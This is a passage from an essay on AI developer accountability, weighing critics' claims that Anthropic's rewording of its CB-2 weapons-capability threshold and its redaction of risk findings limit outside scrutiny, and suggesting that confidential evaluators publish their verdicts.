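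Critics reply that developers will move a vague line when they get close to it. Anthropic's change to its CB-2 threshold gives this objection some support. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the threshold used to focus on models that help moderately resourced teams with expert support, and now covers models that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. A model that greatly helped a team of ordinary experts might have met the old description but not the new one.

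Anthropic called the change a clarification. The new wording accompanied a model released in late May, and in June Anthropic called its judgement that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 "much less clear" than for previous models. The timing does not prove that the company changed the wording to avoid crossing the threshold, since its staff may have found that the old version described the danger badly, as people who use a rule often do. But only Anthropic had to agree to the change. If several governments had adopted the earlier wording, the company could still have changed its own policy, but it would have had to explain why its threshold differed from theirs.

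The critics also reply that secrecy prevents esteem and reputation from working. Companies have good reasons to keep some results private, because a detailed account of how a model could help make a weapon might help someone make one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on what the company redacts, and outsiders can examine only what remains. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, notes that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Those would be expensive for an outside group to repeat, even with full access to the model.

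This objection applies most strongly to weapons, where companies have the best reasons for secrecy. It is why broad public disapproval of such weapons may affect a developer less than one would expect. Evaluators with confidential access could partly solve the problem by publishing their verdict without the dangerous details, provided they were free to publish an unfavourable one.
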